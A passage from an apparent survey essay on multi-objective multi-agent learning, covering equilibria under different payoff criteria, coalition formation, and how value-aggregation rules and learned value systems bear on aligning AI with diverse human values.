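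Under SER, one also has to decide which rounds to average over. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish averaging separately for each signal from averaging across all signals. Their example of separate averaging is an electricity grid, where the price is a signal that stays fixed for an hour or more while appliances decide every ten minutes whether to run.

In the (Im)balancing Act, suppose that the device always recommends M to player 2 and recommends L or R to player 1 with equal probability. If player 1 averages payoffs separately for each signal, obeying L gives (3, 1), worth 10, and no other action does better against M. Player 2 hears the same signal every time and expects (2, 2), worth 4, the best possible, so neither player gains by disobeying. If player 1 instead averages across signals, obeying gives an expected payoff of (2, 2), worth only 8, so player 1 does better by always playing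 L. No other device would produce an equilibrium in that case. Player 1 can always secure at least 10 by ignoring the device, so the device would have to let player 1 play the same extreme every time, and player 2 would then offset that choice.

The paper uses a different device, which recommends L to player 1 three-quarters of the time and R one-quarter. This is a weaker example because the paper only checks whether a player would switch to another fixed action, and player 2 gets 3.75 from either M or R but 4 from an even mixture of the two. Signals that last are also a practical concern, because if player 1 plays L for an hour, player 2 may notice and start playing R.

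Rădulescu and colleagues simulated three games, with 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The agents learned the average payoff vector of each action and then computed their best mixed strategy. In the runs with signals, they had to obey the signals for the first 500 rounds and were then free to ignore them. In the (Im)balancing Act without signals, the agents never settled. They mostly cycled among outcomes that pay (2, 2), so the lack of an equilibrium favoured player 2. With signals, they kept obeying if they averaged payoffs separately for each signal, but gradually stopped if they averaged across signals. Removing M from the game gave much the same pattern. The agents kept following the three-quarters device, which suggests that they never discovered player 2's better reply, perhaps because they had little experience of R.

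The third game has different payoffs, and in it the agents did settle without signals, reaching one of three pure outcomes about 95% of the time. The paper calls all three equilibria, though player 2 could do slightly better in two of them by randomising. In (L, L), player 2 gets (4, 1), which is worth 4, but switching to M one time in six, which gives (1, 2), would raise this to about 4.08. Players 1 and 2 averaged utilities of 13.98 and 4.38 without signals, and 14.99 and 5 with a device that chose at random between the two better outcomes. Both players gained, but mainly because the device kept them out of the worst outcome. Player 2 would still have preferred (M, M) every time, which is worth 6.

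### Forming groups

So far, each player could change only their own action. Instability can also arise when people choose whom to work with. In *Multi-Criteria Coalition Formation Games* (2017), Igarashi and Roijers studied games where every possible group has a public score on each objective and the members weigh the objectives differently. They found that a stable division into groups may not exist, even if utilities are linear and the weights are almost identical.

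For example, suppose Ana, Bo and Cy are looking for an office to share. Each pair would find a different office, and each office is scored on how quiet and how light it is.

| Pair | Quiet, light | Ana (0.49 on quiet) | Bo (0.51) | Cy (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bo | (4, 6) | 5.02 | 4.98 | – |
| Bo and Cy | (5, 5) | – | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ana and Cy | (6, 4) | 4.98 | – | 5.02 |

Working alone scores (1, 1), and putting all three in one office scores (0, 0). Ana would rather share with Bo, Bo with Cy, and Cy with Ana. Whichever pair forms, one member prefers the person left out, who would accept, so no pair is stable. If all three had the same weight of 0.51, Ana and Cy would share and neither would want to leave.

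This takes at least three people. Two can simply share if both want to and otherwise stay apart.

### Games with many steps

Lin and colleagues extended the existence results to games with several steps. When the utility functions are known, an equilibrium always exists under ESR but may not exist under SER. Their version of ESR applies the utility function to the reward at each step, which differs from applying it to the whole run when utilities are non-linear. An equilibrium should also exist when the function is applied to the whole run, if the run is finite and policies can depend on the rewards collected so far.

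They prefer the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which always exists and needs no utility functions. But it may not rule out any joint policies. In the (Im)balancing Act, the two scores always add up to 4, so any gain on one objective is a loss on the other, and every joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

Lin and colleagues also object that ESR can select an option whose average outcome is dominated, such as the steady route chosen by the commuter who judges each day separately. This objection matters only for users who care about their average outcome over many repetitions.

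Their learning algorithm, which explores before anyone has stated any weights, did well in four two-agent environments. They measured the Nash gap, which is the most that either agent was found to gain by deviating, and averaged it over 60 test preferences in each of 10 training runs. For each measure, the table compares the algorithm's result with the best result among four alternatives.

| Environment | Nash gap | Best alternative | Average utility | Best alternative |
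|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | 10.5 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
| Traffic signals | 7.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 61.9 |

Each environment contains a valuable option that random exploration rarely finds. In the negotiation game, for example, an agent has to make low demands for 12 rounds in a row to build a reputation that later benefits both agents. The algorithm's advantage disappeared in versions where these options were easy to reach. The algorithm is therefore better at finding good options, but this does not show that it is better at reconciling preferences. It also needs central control while it collects data.

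Li and colleagues tested their method for agents with private weights in nine environments. It had the highest average utility in all nine, and in six it also had the highest hypervolume, a measure of the quality and range of the trade-offs found. In an environment where drones chase a fleeing target, it scored 528.1, against 397.8 for the next best method and 161.0 for agents that trained with only their own weights. But Li and colleagues did not measure whether any agent could gain by deviating, and Lin and colleagues point out that agents can have high average utility while far from an equilibrium.

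The drone task comes from *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 13 environments that lets researchers compare methods on the same problems. The environments include board games, a crowded beach and a road network where drivers trade travel time against tolls. In the beach tests, with 50 and 100 agents, agents learned better when each was rewarded for the whole beach rather than for its own section. However, every agent in these tests weighted the objectives equally.

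The collection also shows that the basic concepts are still unsettled. Felten and colleagues describe a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in terms of one player's deviations, but their formal definition compares whole joint policies. With a single objective, this definition would exclude mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. The learning algorithms they supply for agents with individual utilities handle only linear utilities, so they offer no starting point for games like the (Im)balancing Act.

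## From differing utilities to the aggregation of human values

The survey by Rădulescu and colleagues does not discuss value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They proposed defining it as a continuing process that includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups' values, a problem similar to the friends' choice of a holiday.

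Applying the survey's framework to value alignment takes three substitutions. The last column uses an example from *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025), which describes how values conflict when social media platforms moderate posts.

| In the survey | In value alignment | On a social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A value | Freedom of expression, or protection from harm |
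| Utility function | A person's value system | How much harm a user would accept for freer speech |
| Social welfare function | The rule for combining value systems | How the platform settles disagreements between users |

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) address pluralistic alignment, meaning alignment with people whose values differ. A pluralistic system should handle several values, let users adjust the trade-offs, and take account of a diverse set of people. Giving each value its own reward lets the system handle several values, and a coverage set of policies lets users adjust the trade-offs without retraining it. One such agent watches its user's reactions and, if the user seems displeased, apologises and picks a policy that fits its revised estimate of their preferences.

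The third requirement is harder. Vamplew and colleagues propose giving each person a utility function over the values and using a system-level function to combine them. This is the survey's setting of a team reward with a social welfare function, since everyone lives with the same system. They knew of no multi-objective learning agent that met all three requirements. Most algorithms in the field work efficiently with only a few objectives, typically two to four, while one widely used theory of human values lists ten.

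Rădulescu made the connection to alignment in the same year, but with many software agents, each representing a different stakeholder. People would state their preferences at the start and, where a decision needs oversight, choose among the solutions at the end. She takes the games without equilibria as a sign that strong disagreement can prevent stable outcomes unless people negotiate or sign contracts. Tzeng and Dignum also favour a multi-agent approach. In their example, residents, developers and advocacy groups negotiate changes to a city's land-use plan. With negotiation, a designer doesn't need to pick a welfare function, but the result depends partly on each side's bargaining power.

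### Averaging everyone's weights

When utilities are linear, the survey's default compromise, averaging everyone's weights, gives the same result as maximising their average utility, because the average of several weighted sums is a weighted sum with the average weights.

Suppose a platform can choose moderation policy A, B or C, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on freedom of expression and protection from harm. One user weights these objectives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9).

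| Policy | First user | Second user | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The average weights are (0.5, 0.5), so A and B both score 5 and C scores 4. Averaging therefore never picks C, although C gives the worse-off user 4 and the other policies give that user only 1. If a third user shares the first one's weights, averaging picks A, which scores about 6.3 to B's 3.7, and the second user gets only 1. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a utility function meant to represent everyone may in practice represent the population's average preferences and neglect minority views.

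They describe two alternatives. The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With two users and weights that sum to 1, C scores highest once the worse-off user's weight exceeds 5/8. The Nash welfare function multiplies the n users' utilities and takes the nth root, so A and B each score 3 and C scores 4.

Averaging looks better if the platform can alternate between A and B. Applying A to half the posts and B to the other half gives each user an average of 5, which both prefer to C. But the averaging rule gives alternating the same score as always using A.

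Like the Lorenz test, adding or averaging utilities assumes that different people's scores are comparable. Requiring everyone's weights to sum to 1 does not ensure this, because the result still depends on the units. Suppose the platform scores the same policies on freedom of expression out of 20 instead of 10 and adjusts both users' weights to express the same preferences as before. The weights become about (0.82, 0.18) and (0.05, 0.95), with an average of (0.44, 0.56), and A now beats B by 8.7 to 5.6.

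Nash welfare avoids this problem because rescaling one person's utilities multiplies every policy's product by the same factor. But it depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every utility in the table would make A beat C.

As with Ann and Ben, users can gain by exaggerating. If both exaggerate, claiming (1, 0) and (0, 1), A and B still tie, but the platform loses information about how much each user cares about the other value. Mechanism design addresses this with payments, but payments are better suited to road contractors than to people expressing views on free speech.

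### When balance on average is enough

Now suppose that both users have the utility function min(v₁, v₂), so a policy is only as good as its lower score. The platform doesn't need a rule for combining their preferences, because they are identical, but it still has to decide whether to choose between A and B by tossing a coin for each post. Under SER, the coin toss has an average score of (5, 5) and so a utility of 5, which is higher than C's 4. Under ESR, the coin toss has a utility of 0, because every post scores 0 on one of the values, so C is better. A user who scrolls past thousands of posts might judge the platform by its average, as under SER, but someone who receives a single threatening message probably won't judge it that way.

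Once the utility functions are known, the problem reduces to a single reward under ESR, but not in general under SER. Under ESR, the platform can reward each outcome with its utility, 0 for A or B and 4 for C, and an ordinary learning algorithm will find C. The coin toss is a counterexample under SER, for the same reason as the athlete's mixed training.

The objection can fail even when everyone has linear utility, if the welfare function is non-linear. If the platform serving the two users with opposite weights maximises the lower of their average utilities, the coin toss beats A, B and C because it gives each user 5 on average. If the platform instead averages the lower utility from each post, the coin toss is worth 1 and C is best. A designer who wants fairness therefore has to decide whether the system must be fair on every occasion or only over time.

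When the utility functions are unknown, nobody can write down the single reward. A coverage set keeps an optimal solution for each possible utility function, but a convex coverage set would leave out C because it is not optimal under any linear weights.

### Learning value systems from choices

If people can't state their utility functions, a system might infer them from their choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) does this with survey data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The paper assumes that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

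Their method jointly learns a shared scoring of every route on each value, called a grounding, and a small number of value systems, each a set of linear weights on the three values. The algorithm assigns each traveller to the value system that best predicts that traveller's choices, refits the weights to each group, and repeats. Occasional random changes keep it from settling too early on a poor grouping.

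With a single value system for everyone, the model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices and put nearly all the weight on comfort. With three value systems, it matched 84.5%.

| Group | Travellers (average over 10 runs) | Main weight | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% |

The groups differ in trip purpose in ways that make sense, although the model was not trained to find these differences. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. A single value system left out the main concern of about a third of the travellers. It was even more one-sided than an average of the three groups' weights by size, which would give comfort a weight of only about 0.69.

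The gain of 3.8 percentage points is modest, and the number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. Two groups scored best on the paper's measure, which balances accuracy against how distinct the groups are, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three because two barely improved the match.

A more flexible model, trained on all the choices as if one person had made them, matched about 96%, but its internal scores no longer corresponded to time, cost or comfort. Some of that fit may be memorisation, since each traveller judged different pairs of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that linear weights on simple values do not fully explain people's choices. They accept lower accuracy in return for a model that people can understand.

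In the survey's taxonomy, this is a case of individual rewards and individual utilities, because each traveller takes their own trip. The travellers don't affect one another, so there is no equilibrium to find. If a railway used the three value systems to design one timetable for everybody, the travellers would share a team reward, and the railway would need a welfare function.

The study also illustrates the objection that some values resist numerical trade-offs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may be incomplete because some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. Yet their definition of a value system requires it to rank any two options, and a numerical model does this by setting an exchange rate between values, even if the people it describes don't have one. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was clearly more comfortable,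 for instance because one had fewer changes but longer intervals between trains. The researchers let the model fill in these rankings, and suspect that this is why the single value system relied so heavily on comfort.

A coverage set also does not help someone who finds two options impossible to compare. According to Tzeng and Dignum, researchers have not agreed on how to model such conflicts.

Tzeng and Dignum also give an example that casts doubt on the shared grounding. One person may defend a polluting factory as good for the community because it brings jobs, while another opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Both appeal to the same value but would score the factory differently on it. A shared scoring is much easier to accept for train journeys.

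In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to tasks with many steps. The extended method also learns a policy for each group and keeps collecting comparisons as it learns. They tested it on two simulated societies. In one, 15 agents with five value systems judged how firefighters should weigh professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents with 14 value systems judged how a car should balance reaching its destination, protecting pedestrians and giving a comfortable ride.

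In the firefighting task, the method matched 96.8% of the average agent's preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier algorithm. In the driving task, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%. The method usually found four of the five value systems among the firefighters, while the earlier algorithm typically found two. But all the simulated agents had linear utilities, as the method assumes, so these tests can't show how well it would work for people whose utilities aren't linear. The method also needs many comparisons.

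Everyone scores a given course of action in nearly the same way, so this is the setting of team rewards with individual utilities. The learned policies amount to a small coverage set for the groups that actually exist. This avoids aggregation as long as each group can have its own policy. That may be possible for car owners, but not for a fire brigade, because it can't follow two policies at the same fire.

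### Steering one language model

In a common-agency game, a model from economics, several principals each offer incentives to the same agent. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game to steer a language model without retraining it. The principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each represented by a reward model, a program that scores text. The user chooses a weight for each objective.

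The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every principal attaches an incentive to each of the 50 likeliest tokens, up to the limit of its own weighted score for that token. The probability of a token x then becomes proportional to

π₀(x)·exp(Y(x)/τ)

where π₀ is the original probability, Y is the sum of the incentives, and τ controls how closely the model sticks to its original behaviour. At τ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, raising a token's total incentive by 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. A principal's payoff is its weighted score minus the incentive it offers, averaged over the model's choices. Offering more steers the model but costs more, and the algorithm looks for an equilibrium among the principals' offers.

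Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium leads to a unique policy, and that this policy maximises the user's weighted sum of scores, minus penalties for departing from the original model. So although the method doesn't add up the scores directly, its result is still the best policy by a single criterion.

Formally, the game has a team reward with individual utilities, since all the principals judge the same text by different standards. But only the user's preferences count, so for the user the game is a case of team utility. The second proof partly answers Hayes and colleagues' criticism of treating one user's objectives as separate agents, but the penalties grow with the number of principals. For example, splitting helpfulness into two identical objectives with half the weight each would leave the user's preferences unchanged, yet by the paper's formula the model would stay closer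 to its original behaviour.

The main experiment used 1,000 test prompts and Alpaca-7B, a small and now old model. The paper's method achieved a hypervolume of 261.26, against 114.05 for the best of three other methods. Its score for how well the answers matched the requested weights was 0.795, against 0.513. The paper describes these as improvements of more than 200% and 150%, but the increases are about 129% and 55%. With humour as a third objective and a different base model, the gains over the only other method compared were much smaller, from 7.17 to 7.26 in hypervolume and from 0.684 to 0.723 in the match with the weights.

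A system could serve several people by making them the principals, but someone would then have to set their weights, which limit how much influence each person can have. The growing penalties would also be a problem, since a larger group with the same total weight would tend to steer the model less. People could also exaggerate their scores, unlike fixed reward models. *LEMUR* (2026) is closer to this case because it learns a separate reward model for each person or group the system serves and then searches for a compromise among them.

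### Choosing the rule

Every method that produces one policy for everyone needs a rule for combining preferences, and better learning algorithms don't supply one. Tzeng and Dignum call this "fundamentally a normative and social choice problem". In the two-user example, a designer who maximises average utility picks A or B, while one who protects the worse-off user picks C, even if both designers agree on every number in the table. Vamplew and colleagues mention that people could vote on the policies in a coverage set, but this takes time and has the known weaknesses of voting systems.

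The choice can arise even before a system has learned anyone's preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to divide a limited budget of human feedback among different types of user, according to how well the system already predicts each type's preferences. Maximizing average accuracy means collecting feedback wherever an extra answer improves predictions most, whereas helping the users whose preferences the system predicts worst means directing the budget to them, even if each answer improves predictions less.
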